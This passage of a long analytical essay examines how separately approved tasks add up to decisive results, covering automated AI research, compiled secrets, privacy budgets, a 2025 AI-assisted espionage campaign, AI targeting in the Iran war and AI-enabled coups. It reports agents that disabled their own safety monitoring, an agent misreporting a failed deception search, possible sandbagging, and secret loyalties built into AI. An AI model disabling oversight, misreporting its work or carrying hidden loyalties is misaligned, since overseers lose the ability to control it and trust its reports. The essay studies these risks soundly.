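as long as r is less than 1. With 1,000 jobs to start with, the total is 2,000 if r is 0.5, and 10,000 if r is 0.9. If r reaches 1, the expected total has no limit. An AI told to improve the next model could easily keep r above 1, because a model can always be a little better. The robot with the cauldron had the same problem with buckets, except that each bucket would now be a separate job that somebody had approved.

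People could prevent limited AI tasks from adding up to a decisive outcome by limiting the series as well as each task. They could fix the total computing power in advance, or allow only people to add tasks. Competition makes both measures less likely. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* argues that companies have a strong incentive to remove people from the process, because the first to automate it could gain a decisive advantage.

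Anthropic has set an early-warning threshold for automated research that applies to the whole series of tasks, but it only works if someone notices when the company reaches it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the threshold.

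AI that plans its own work also has to decide what its instructions allow. On 20 October OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. Such small faults could matter more when each model helps to build the next. According to The Decoder, Anthropic has warned that if AI began improving itself without people, rare cases of misalignment might compound, "growing more frequent but less understood until we lose control of them".

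### Using the same method for safety research

If AI can speed up the research that makes it more capable, it might also speed up the research that makes it safe. An internal experiment at Anthropic supports this. It tested ways to train a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher, a stand-in for people supervising AI that knows more than they do. Suppose the weak teacher answers 60 percent of questions correctly, and the strong model would reach 80 percent if trained on perfect answers. Researchers measure how much of that 20-point gap they can recover using only the weak teacher. The Next Web reports that two people recovered 23 percent of the gap in a week, which would bring the strong model in this example to 64.6 percent. Kirgis and colleagues list the experiment among those in which AI agents beat human experts.

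The agents had a score to improve, but not all safety research has one. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has since joined Anthropic, distinguished experiments from conceptual research. People can check experiments much as they check other work on AI. Conceptual research includes arguments such as whether a training method will still work on systems far more capable than any that exist. Experts often can't agree on whether such an argument is good, so they would struggle to judge thousands of them produced by AI.

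Carlsmith nevertheless thought that people had a real chance of success. AI could first run many experiments, including some on how to supervise AI and detect deception, and the results would make it safer to use AI for conceptual work. In *AI for AI safety* (2025), he described a "sweet spot" in which AI is capable enough to help a great deal but not yet able to overpower the people in charge of it. He also thought the effort could fail because people might be unable to evaluate the work, AI with aims of its own might do it badly on purpose, or companies might not allow enough time.

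There is already some evidence on the first of these. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments in a recent set of METR tests. The agent that gave up on its detector is a more worrying example. If an agent working on capabilities wrongly concludes that something can't be done, the company misses an improvement. But if an agent looking for signs that a model is deceiving people gives up after 14 hours and reports that there are none, the company may release a dangerous model.

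Even perfectly honest AI might not help enough if human judgement remains slow. Suppose a developer is 24 months away from a dangerous model, and making it safe will take 12 months of experiments followed by 12 months of human judgement. The safety work would finish just in time. Suppose instead that AI doubles the pace of development and makes the safety experiments ten times faster. The dangerous model then arrives in 12 months, but the safety work takes 1.2 + 12 = 13.2 months. Anthropic has said that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development so that alignment research can keep up. A pause of about five weeks would be enough in this example, provided that every other developer close to building such a model paused too.

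## Harmful results from individually harmless requests

AI companies choose the series of tasks when they use their own models for research, but customers choose it when the companies sell them access. A company can refuse any single request, but, much like one of the ten lenders, it seldom knows what a customer will do with the answer or what other tools the customer has.

Companies test each model before release and screen requests afterwards. Both checks can be accurate and still miss harm that appears only when requests or models are combined. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2025) showed in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that people can misuse a combination of AI models even when each one is safe by itself.

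The problem is older than AI. Governments that keep secrets and statisticians who publish data about people have both had to deal with facts that are harmless individually but harmful when combined.

### Secrets made of unclassified facts

Suppose a country has 500 missile silos. A farmer who lives beside one can see it, so there is little point in keeping that silo's location secret. A map of all 500 would be far more useful to an enemy than the location of one.

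American officials may classify information only if they can reasonably expect its unauthorized release to damage national security. Section 1.7(e) of *Executive Order 13526* (2009) lets them classify a compilation of unclassified items if together the items reveal an "association or relationship" that meets this standard and that the separate items don't reveal. The order is still in force, and the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO, 2026), which oversees classification, cited it as the authority for a notice on using AI with classified information.

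The rule doesn't specify how many items make a list secret. If one silo's location is public but a list of all 500 is secret, an official still has to decide about a list of 23, or of 499. *Classification of Compilations of Information*, a 1992 essay by the classification specialist Arvin Quist, uses this example to argue that officials generally shouldn't classify such lists at all. If every location is public, an enemy can also map the silos, so officials who want to protect the map must keep some of the locations secret.

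The US Atomic Energy Commission gave similar advice in 1959 about production and shipping records. A single record revealed very little, but someone with enough of them could work out how much material a plant was making. The commission advised classifying enough individual records that nobody could work out the total from the rest. Like capping every loan at $3,000, this protects the whole by restricting the parts, but officials have to classify many records that would be harmless alone.

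Quist also argued that because one unclassified fact does no damage, any number of them together do none. He assumes that the total damage is the sum of the damage from each fact, and the silos show why it may not be. His point about the enemy's map is much stronger, though he assumes that compiling takes no effort. If a foreign agent would need years to find 500 silos, the delay has some value. AI that can read and compare vast numbers of documents removes much of that delay, so this point is stronger now than when Quist made it.

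The Pentagon seems to share this worry. In July 2026 it took down 25 years of unclassified reports from its weapons testing office because AI might turn them into classified intelligence, according to ThreatCluster's *Pentagon Removes 25 Years of Weapons Testing Reports to Enhance Security*. Critics objected that this made the Pentagon harder to oversee. The removal also came too late to affect any rival who had already saved the reports.

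AI may soon help make these decisions as well. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) describes a trial of an automated classification system at a department with a backlog of about 140 million paper pages. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Lawrence that automation could reduce mistakes. But faster release could make it easier for an adversary to work out a secret from declassified pieces. A system that assessed each page separately would clear the backlog quickly without detecting what the pages revealed together.

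Classifying more information has drawbacks. Wallin pointed out that excessive secrecy can keep information from allies who need it. It also keeps the public from judging what the government does, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* argues. In 2017, the last year with usable figures, officials reported 49 million decisions that applied an existing classification to new material, too many for anyone to have compared each document with all the others.

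### A budget for privacy

Statisticians have a more exact way to keep track of a total. Suppose a company with 20 employees publishes their average salary, which is $60,000. Maria then leaves, and the company publishes the average for the other 19, which is $59,000. Neither figure reveals what anyone earns, but together they reveal Maria's salary:

20 × $60,000 − 19 × $59,000 = $79,000.

Differential privacy is a method of preventing this by adding random noise to every published answer. Its strength depends on a number called ε (epsilon), which limits how much one person's record can affect the answer. Let D and D′ be two versions of a database that differ only in Maria's record. For every possible answer a, the method guarantees that

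Pr(a | D) ≤ e^ε × Pr(a | D′),

and the same with D and D′ swapped. A smaller ε gives more privacy and needs more noise. If ε is 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105, so no answer is more than about 10.5 percent likelier under one version than under the other. Suppose a colleague knows everyone else's salary and thinks there is a 50 percent chance that Maria earns more than $70,000. One answer can raise that estimate to 52.5 percent at most.

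Now suppose the company publishes k answers, each with its own independent noise. The probability of the whole set is the product of the separate probabilities. Each answer can change the ratio between the two versions by a factor of at most e^ε, so k answers can change it by at most

e^ε × e^ε × ... × e^ε = e^(kε).

The guarantee for the whole set is therefore kε. For a hundred answers at ε = 0.1, the total is 10, which allows the odds to change by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. The colleague could in principle go from 50 percent to 99.995 percent certain, even though each answer met a strict standard.

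The total of 10 is an upper limit, and the real loss of privacy may be much smaller. *Composition of Differential Privacy* (2022) presents several theorems for calculating such limits. A standard refinement lowers the limit in this example to about 6.3, if we accept roughly a one-in-a-million chance that it fails.

A data holder therefore needs to fix a total in advance and divide it among the questions. With a total of 1, it could answer ten questions at 0.1 each or 100 questions at 0.01 each. For a question about how many people fit some description, a common method gives a typical error of about 1/ε people, which is ten people in the first case and 100 in the second. Allowing more questions therefore makes each answer less accurate. Once the total is used up, the data holder has to refuse all further questions, including harmless ones from honest researchers.

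A single budget also has to cover everyone who might share what they learn. If ten researchers each get a separate budget of 1, together they can learn up to 10.

NIST said that large technology companies and the US Census Bureau have used differential privacy successfully, but warned that a lack of standards makes it harder to use well. Near, Darais and colleagues (2025) wrote NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* to help organizations evaluate suppliers' promises of privacy.

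AI companies can't simply copy this arrangement. A privacy budget works because the data holder knows the privacy loss from each answer before giving it, and because these losses add up. Nobody knows how to measure how much a chatbot's answer adds to the risk of harm. An explanation of how a disease spreads might be useless to one person but the last thing another needs to cause harm. In Spera's example with two capabilities, the first does no harm and adding the second makes the combination dangerous, so a running total would give no warning. A cap on the number of requests might work better against a rival that is copying a model from its answers, but it would also stop a hospital or a software company that uses the model all day.

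### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known real case. In mid-September 2025, the company noticed suspicious use of Claude Code. It concluded with high confidence that a group sponsored by the Chinese state was using the tool to try to spy on about 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group got into a small number of them.

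Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work. People chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six important points in each campaign. At its busiest, the AI made thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic first reported "thousands of requests per second" and corrected this the next day.

Each task looked legitimate in isolation, according to Anthropic's full report, but Anthropic eventually detected the group from its sustained activity. By then, some break-ins had already succeeded. Anthropic spent ten days working out the extent of the operation. It banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organizations and worked with the authorities. It also improved its automatic screening and began developing ways to detect such attacks earlier.

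Other specialists doubted that the AI had been as independent as Anthropic suggested. Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* reports both alarm and scepticism. In TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, critics said the company had probably understated the human role, and some suspected the claims were marketing. Anthropic could see only what the group did with Claude, so it had to estimate how much work people did elsewhere.

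The share of the work an AI does is also a poor measure of its independence. If people do a tenth of the work, but that tenth includes choosing the victims and deciding when to go further, the operation still depends on them. People were also needed to check Claude's claims, because it often exaggerated what it had found and sometimes invented results, including login details that didn't work.

These doubts are about who deserves credit for the campaign, and they do little to weaken the evidence that tasks which look ordinary one at a time can add up to espionage. The campaign settled no contest between states, so it was not decisive in the sense used here. But the planners got useful results from an executor that its developer had trained to refuse this kind of work.

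### Novices in a real laboratory

A combination of tasks can also achieve less than its parts suggest. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, participants attempted tasks that together model the laboratory work of producing a virus. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the usual safety filters switched off.

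The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

Yet the people with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. They did best at growing cells, where 69 percent succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the others. The difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. If the gain was real, nothing else improved, and success at one task was independent of success at the others, the proportion who completed all three tasks would rise from 6.6 to about 8.2 percent, or about one more person in a group of 77. The increase would be this small because a harder task would still stop nearly everybody.

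The trial did not test whether the novices had the skill to join the parts together. They worked on separate tasks and were never asked to combine the results into one continuous project. Hong and colleagues suspected that novices had trouble recognizing wrong answers and knowing what to ask next. The models often gave incorrect details for one of the harder tasks, and people in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

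The spies were better placed in these respects. Anthropic described them as well resourced and professionally coordinated, and they could check Claude's claims against the systems they were attacking. A novice whose cells die may not know whether the cause was bad advice or poor technique. The two cases differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of skill, but they are consistent with the idea that partial help is most useful to people who already know how to use it.

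The trial was also too small to rule out a substantial benefit. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it, but the comparison rests on only nine people who finished. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made people 1.3 times as likely to complete the core set, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.4. Models have improved greatly since the trial, and even in 2025 Hong and colleagues didn't regard their result as a worst-case estimate.

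### What should the check cover?

A developer can look for harm in a single request, in everything an account does, in what a model can do, or in what people can do with all the tools available to them. The last is often called the ecosystem.

| What the developer assesses | What it can find | What it can miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A request | A plainly harmful question | The project the request belongs to | Refusing honest people whose questions sound alarming |
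| An account | A pattern over time | What other accounts are doing | Keeping and searching private conversations |
| A model | What the model can do alone | What it adds to other tools | Testing before every release |
| The ecosystem | What people can do with everything available | Whatever companies don't share | Slow studies, and sharing data between rivals |

An index entry for Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report lists 37 numbered groups, so the company evidently already tracks the people behind the activity, not just single accounts. This makes sense after the 2025 campaign, in which the activity as a whole was much more revealing than its parts.

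A company can find patterns that span several years only by keeping several years of conversations. This intrudes on the privacy of honest users, who ask chatbots about illnesses, debts and failing marriages. Longer records also produce more false alarms. Suppose a company flags anyone who asks about both of two sensitive subjects. Each month, 1 percent of honest users ask about the first and 1 percent about the second, independently. If the company compares only requests from the same month, it will flag about 0.6 percent of honest users over five years. If it compares requests from all five years, it will flag about 20 percent.

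Some of the people a monitoring system flags will be doing valuable work. A security specialist looking for weaknesses in a bank's computers asks many of the same questions as a thief. Anthropic defended releasing capable models partly by arguing that defenders need the same abilities, and its own investigators used Claude to analyse the evidence from the espionage campaign. A company could reduce the harm to honest users by having a person review each case before it bans anyone, but this would mean letting a stranger read users' conversations.

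Tests of the ecosystem avoid this because they study volunteers. Hong and colleagues' trial was partly such a test. It compared participants who could mix models from three companies with people who had only the internet, so it measured what AI added to the tools people already had. A company that tests its own model in isolation doesn't learn this. But the eight-week trial scheduled nearly 24,000 hours of laboratory time. Two of the companies released new models during the trial, and the results came out six months after it ended.

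Measuring what each model adds can also make responsibility depend on the order in which models are released. Suppose 1 percent of people who attempt something harmful would succeed with no AI. The figure stays at 1 percent with model A or model B alone, but rises to 10 percent with both. If A comes out first, its developer can truthfully report that it adds nothing, and B then seems to add nine percentage points. The same increase seems to come from A if B is released first.

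The second developer could hold its model back, but it would then carry the whole burden of preventing a danger that both models create. The first developer may not be able to help, because nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. A finding that a model adds no danger applies only to the tools that existed when it was tested, so a company that still controls access to its model could test it again whenever another developer releases an important new one.

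## Humans in charge of the sequence: military targeting and the seizure of power

In the espionage campaign of 2025, the people who chose the tasks hid their purpose from the company whose AI did most of the work. A military command has less to hide, since everyone knows who is in charge, the law gives commanders authority over the sequence of tasks, and somebody is supposed to approve each use of force. Most proposals for bounded tasks rely on a responsible planner like this. The US military used AI in this way, on a very large scale, in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026.

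### From intelligence to a strike

Palantir, an American data-analysis company, makes the Maven Smart System, the main software the US military uses to plan strikes. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* describes staff clicking, dragging and dropping in a single program, which reduces hours or days of work to minutes. In general terms, the work goes like this:

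1. Commanders decide what the campaign is for and what kinds of site to attack.
2. Planners choose which data the software will use.
3. The software combines the data, suggests targets and ranks them.
4. It helps planners match weapons to targets.
5. A person approves or rejects each strike.
6. Forces carry out the strike, and somebody assesses the result.

Software does most of steps 3 and 4, and people are responsible for the rest. Other companies' products worked alongside Palantir's. According to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by a US Air Force officer, Anthropic's Claude added a layer of reasoning within Maven, and Anduril's Lattice combined data from sensors.

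The head of Air Force Special Operations Command said that AI had cut the time needed to get intelligence to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds, which made American crews safer.

### One target every 86 seconds

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. A day has 86,400 seconds, so they struck one target every 86 seconds on average. It is tempting to conclude that an officer had 86 seconds to consider each target, but the figure describes how often the strikes came. The average review time depends on how many people did the reviewing and for how long:

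review time per target = (number of reviewers × hours each one worked) / number of targets

One person working non-stop through that day would have had 86 seconds for each of 1,000 targets. Fifty people working non-stop would have had 72 minutes per target. If those 50 had started 30 days earlier and worked eight hours a day, they would have had 12 hours per target.

Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI* reports that officials had been developing potential targets in Iran for several years and had reportedly added hundreds more in the weeks before the attack. Some targets may therefore have received long scrutiny and others very little. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that the time for review was "exceedingly small", but he gave no figure.

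An early review can also go out of date. An analyst might spend 12 hours on a site and reach the right conclusion, only for somebody to build a wall through the middle of it later. The review would miss that change unless someone looked again shortly before the strike.

### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children; other counts go as high as 175. The school was next to a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's military, on land that was once part of the same complex.

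The fullest account of the causes comes from Bloomberg, which spoke to officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon review. According to IBTimes UK's summary, *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026), the causes included outdated intelligence, cuts to staff who work to prevent civilian harm, and reliance on Palantir's system. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, adds that an analyst had noted changes at the site years earlier, but the people planning the strike missed the note because the military's systems weren't connected.

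Others could have noticed too. According to Semafor, satellite photographs showed new walls and a separate entrance, and there was a fair amount of public information about the school. But a reviewer with only the old information had little reason to doubt that the site was military. A second reviewer with the same file would probably have agreed, just as repeated votes by one AI model can confirm a shared mistake.

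People disagree about how much to blame the software. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Semafor's sources blamed people.

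These accounts can be reconciled, because software that works as designed can still recommend a school as a target if the records describe it as part of a military base. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran*, an analysis by researchers in international law, notes that planners choose the data for such systems and that the systems can flag old data for them to check. The institute argues that if outdated data caused the strike, people could have prevented it.

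Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that protect civilians, and so don't get them. This makes militaries partly responsible for the design.

### "A human makes the final decision"

Claude's part in the strike is unclear. In June Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he didn't know what role, if any, it had played (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*). heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports that a chatbot such as Claude apparently wasn't decisive in choosing the targets. Amodei also said that a human makes the final decision. He argued that such a use therefore "doesn't even violate our red lines" (Krishan, 2026, *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*). David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he too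 believed a human had made the final call at Minab.

They may well be right, but we learn from it who was responsible and little about how good the check was. An officer who approves a target from an old file has still formally made the final decision. Anthropic supplied part of the system but couldn't see how the customer had used it.

Hurried people also make deadly mistakes without AI. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Investigators blamed errors by an overwhelmed crew.

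AI lets commanders strike more targets, so the total number of mistakes can rise even if the error rate falls. If one approved target in 1,000 is a mistake, a campaign against 13,000 targets would include 13 mistakes on average. If AI halved that error rate but let commanders strike ten times as many targets, they would make five times as many mistakes. In Lewis's experience, civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and he warned that AI which simply copies current military tasks can speed up that kind of error.

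Asking an AI to do the challenging may not help either. Vals, a firm that tests AI models, ran simulations in which Claude Opus 5.5 marked an Iranian primary school as a military target in 69 to 72 percent of trials, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* (2026). The model came out months after the February strike, so the result can't explain that strike, but it is a reason to test any AI reviewer before relying on it.

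### An inquiry nobody has published

Lewis thought the biggest risk was that nobody would check the results afterwards. The Pentagon did open an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. By then President Trump had already blamed Iran, without giving evidence.

In July, members of Congress demanded the findings on the Minab school strike. In October, Bloomberg reported that advisers to Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, had told staff the report would come out after the midterm elections on 3 November at the earliest. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) said the report had been almost finished for months. O'Connor found that the Pentagon had still not released it by 26 November. Meanwhile, a United Nations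 mission had found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

Voters are one of the few groups who can replace the people planning a war, and they had to vote without the official findings. They still had influence, since even Trump acknowledged that the war had probably contributed to his party's defeats. But they judged the war as a whole, and knew much less than the Pentagon about how its officers had chosen and approved targets.

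### Thousands of strikes and no decisive outcome

US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, said they had achieved their military objectives by reducing Iran's ability to threaten the region. Yet O'Connor reports that nearly nine months after the war began, Iran was still attacking American forces there and the few oil tankers that risked passing through the Strait of Hormuz. In July Cooper reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted.

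The planners had nearly run out of tasks without ending the war. Someone can check whether a missile destroyed a building, but 13,000 such checks don't show whether an enemy will stop fighting. Feldstein thought leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. The software helped them find and strike targets, but it wasn't designed to judge whether more strikes would achieve their goals.

### Three ways for a planner to fail

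A planner may have bad aims, be unable to judge the plan, or approve it too fast. These failures can look the same from outside, because in each case a person signs an order and people suffer. But they need different remedies, which the table illustrates with invented examples.

| Failure | Example | What might help | What would not help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad aims | An officer knows the building is a school and orders the strike anyway | Other people who can refuse the order | A newer photograph |
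| Cannot judge the plan | The officer studies the file for a day, but the file is ten years old | New information from a separate source | Another day with the same file |
| Approves too fast | The officer has a new photograph but 200 targets to approve before lunch | More reviewers or fewer targets | More photographs |

The reported causes of the Minab strike mostly belong in the second and third rows. The old records suggest that the planner couldn't judge the plan, while the staff cuts and reliance on Maven suggest that nobody took enough time. Press reports can't establish how much each contributed, which is one reason the inquiry matters. If the Pentagon responded only by requiring longer reviews, officers could still be checking plans against outdated records.

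### Seizing power without followers

The main analysis of a planner with bad aims is *AI-Enabled Coups* by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025). It starts from the fact that even dictators need soldiers to follow their orders, officials to run the government and workers to keep the economy going, and that all of these people can refuse.

In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained President Gorbachev and tried to take control of the country. They needed troops to storm the Russian parliament building, but key commanders refused, and the coup collapsed within three days.

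A coup is much safer for its leader when fewer people have to take part. Suppose it needs the help of 100 people, and each has a 5 percent chance of refusing or warning somebody. If they decide independently, the chance that none of them does is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 percent. If AI does most of the work and the coup needs only five people, the chance is about 77 percent. These numbers are only illustrative, since real soldiers influence one another and many coups have succeeded.

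As with the critics in Drexler's open agency, a hundred copies of one model would add little protection, because they may all respond to an order in the same way.

Davidson and colleagues describe three ways that advanced AI could make a coup easier:

- Political or military leaders could replace human staff with AI systems that are loyal only to them.
- The head of an AI project could build in a secret loyalty. Military robots might pass every security test and later help that person seize power.
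- A few people could keep for themselves an AI that is far better than humans at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people or breaking into computers. They could use it to gain power until they were strong enough to attempt a coup.

A coup of this kind depends on AI that is more capable than people across a wide range of work, and on governments giving it real authority. Maven is far from that. The war on Iran still needed pilots, sailors and mechanics, any of whom could in principle have refused an order. The analysis is a warning, and nobody has yet carried out such a coup.

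### Orders that look ordinary

Developers could train AI to refuse to help with a coup. This would stop a leader who asks for one openly, but a careful leader would ask for something else. Suppose an interior minister gives these orders to AI systems over six months:

- Update the list of people who may enter the parliament building.
- Move the security robots to the two main gates during repairs.
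- Test a backup control room for the national broadcaster.
- Draft a regulation that lets the minister postpone a session of parliament after a flood.
- Send security reports only to the minister's office, to prevent leaks.

Each order has an innocent explanation, and none tells an AI to seize power, so no AI gets the chance to refuse such an order. Together, the orders let the minister keep members out of parliament, control the news and stop anyone else from finding out.

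Refusing one of the five would achieve little. If an AI objected to the flood regulation, the minister could reword it, ask a human lawyer or do without it. News of the objection would not reach the systems at the gates unless somebody passed it on. Human staff in the same building might discuss their work and become suspicious, although strict secrecy can prevent this, as it did for most workers on the Manhattan Project.

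A useful check would therefore have to cover all the orders together, like the shared register that would have revealed the borrower's ten loans. The results would also have to go to someone other than the minister, because even a complete record of the orders protects nobody if only the person who gave them reads it.

### Proposed safeguards and their drawbacks

Davidson and colleagues want AI projects to set and enforce rules against misuse, test their systems for secret loyalties, and share their most advanced systems with several groups. They want governments to adopt principles for their own use of advanced AI, to supervise the leading projects more closely, and to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. If the robots at the parliament gates came from three suppliers, a secret loyalty built into one company's product would give its owner control of only some of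 them.

The proposal to share advanced systems would make it harder for a single group to dominate the others, but it would also give access to more people who might use the systems to attack a bank or make a weapon. Restricting access to a few trusted people reduces that danger but creates the one that Davidson and colleagues describe. Sharing access with courts, legislators and independent auditors might be a reasonable compromise, because they can check the government's use of AI without making the same tools available to everyone.

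Rules against coups also require someone to decide what counts as one. Suppose a president declares an emergency, parliament votes that the declaration is invalid, and the courts haven't ruled. Both sides order the AI systems that guard the capital to obey them. Obeying the president may help a coup, but refusing may help parliament remove a lawful president. Doing nothing would favour whoever already controls the capital. Clear rules agreed in advance would settle many cases, but a leader who planned ahead might change the law first.

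Another difficulty is that some of the people who would have to adopt the safeguards are the ones they are meant to restrain. A head of government might see no reason to buy systems that could refuse an order. The best time to agree on such rules is probably before anyone knows who will hold power when the rules are needed.

An AI-enabled coup would also be risky for its leader. In the online discussion of the analysis, one participant argued that the leader would have to trust the AI and couldn't easily use people to control it at the same time, so the attempt would make it much easier for an AI with its own aims to take power. This risk might discourage a cautious leader, but a reckless one could still try. The same participant pointed out that if the AI did hand power to the person who had asked for it, that would be evidence that alignment was working.

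### A temptation that returns with every order

That outcome would also be a success for a task AGI in the narrow sense that the system would have done what its user asked and stopped. Arbital's entry on task-directed AGI says the design's obvious disadvantage is "moral hazard", meaning that the system may tempt its users. A sovereign, which acts on its own, mainly tempts people while they are building it, whereas a task AGI brings "ongoing moral hazard" because its users have to decide repeatedly what to do with it.

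Even a small temptation adds up. Suppose an official has a 1 in 1,000 chance each week of giving in and using the system to seize power. Over ten years, or about 520 weeks, the chance of it happening at least once is

1 − 0.999⁵²⁰ ≈ 41 percent.

Replacing the official every year wouldn't lower this figure if each successor faced the same temptation.

The war on Iran suggests a milder form of the same problem. Even a commander who doesn't want absolute power can be tempted by a system that makes another 1,000 targets easy to find. When each strike takes less work to prepare, people are less likely to stop and ask whether it is worth doing. If commanders then order more strikes than they would otherwise have chosen, the campaign as a whole can go further than it should, even when every strike is lawful and carefully checked.

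Each new decision also gives other people another chance to intervene. A court can block the tenth order after seeing the first nine, or voters can remove an official. The makers of a sovereign with the wrong aims might never get a chance to correct it.

Requiring two people to approve each order would also help. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving in during any week, and their decisions are independent, the chance that both give in during the same week is one in a million. Over ten years, the total risk falls from 41 percent to about 0.05 percent. But if the second person signs whatever the first has signed, because they have 200 more orders to approve that morning, the risk returns to 41 percent.

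## Iran's nuclear programme and the South China Sea islands: how rivals answer a visible sequence

The war on Iran was partly a response to steps Iran had been taking for two decades. It had enriched uranium to higher and higher levels, and its rivals could follow its progress because international inspectors reported on much of the work. Israel and the United States eventually bombed Iran's plants. China also worked in full view when it built artificial islands in the South China Sea between 2013 and about 2016, but nobody used force to stop it.

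A plan can fail even if its tasks are well chosen and all succeed, because a rival may intervene. Whether rivals do so depends on more than how much they dislike the likely result.

### Most of the enrichment work comes early

Unlike the wartime plants at Oak Ridge, Iran's enrichment plants use centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed to raise the share of uranium-235. Power reactors typically run on uranium with less than 5 percent uranium-235, research reactors can use 20 percent, and weapons typically need about 90 percent (US Congressional Research Service, 2026).

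These figures make 5 percent look like a small start on the way to 90, but it is most of the journey. Imagine taking 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, keeping the seven or so that are uranium-235 and removing only the others:

| Share of uranium-235 | Atoms left | Share of the work needed to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7% (natural) | 1,000 | None |
| 5% | 140 | 67% |
| 20% | 35 | 89% |
| 60% | 12 | 97% |
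| 90% | 8 | 100% |

Enriching to 5 percent removes 860 atoms, while going from 60 to 90 percent removes only about four more. The last column uses separative work, the standard measure of enrichment effort, for a plant assumed to leave 0.3 percent uranium-235 in its waste. At such a plant, a kilogram of 5 percent uranium takes about 7.2 units of work and a kilogram of 90 percent uranium takes about 193. About 130 of those 193 units go into producing 18 kilograms at 5 percent, which contain as much uranium-235 as one kilogram at 90 percent.

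A country that makes reactor fuel has done two-thirds of the enrichment work needed to use the same uranium-235 in a weapon, whatever it intends. To make a bomb, it would also have to build a device that makes the enriched uranium explode.

### The 2015 agreement

Iran began enriching uranium to less than 5 percent in 2006 and to nearly 20 percent in 2010. In 2015 it agreed with the United States and five other powers to limit its programme in return for relief from sanctions. It could enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent and keep no more than 300 kilograms of it, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checked compliance. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production*, these limits would have kept Iran a year or more from having enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb for at least ten years. Some limits were due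 to start expiring in January 2026.

President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in 2018 and restored sanctions. Iran kept to the limits for about a year, then broke them one at a time. It resumed enriching uranium to 20 percent in January 2021 and reached 60 percent that April. Iranian officials described the early breaches as reversible. Enriched uranium can be diluted, but the engineers keep what they learned by enriching it.

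By 13 June 2025 the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, as EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports. With further enrichment, that was enough for about ten weapons, at about 42 kilograms each. *Iran's nuclear capabilities face intensified scrutiny amid military strikes* (2026) cites a US intelligence estimate from that May that Iran could produce weapons-grade uranium in "probably less than one week", so the warning time had fallen from a year to a few days.

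### The attacks and what they achieved

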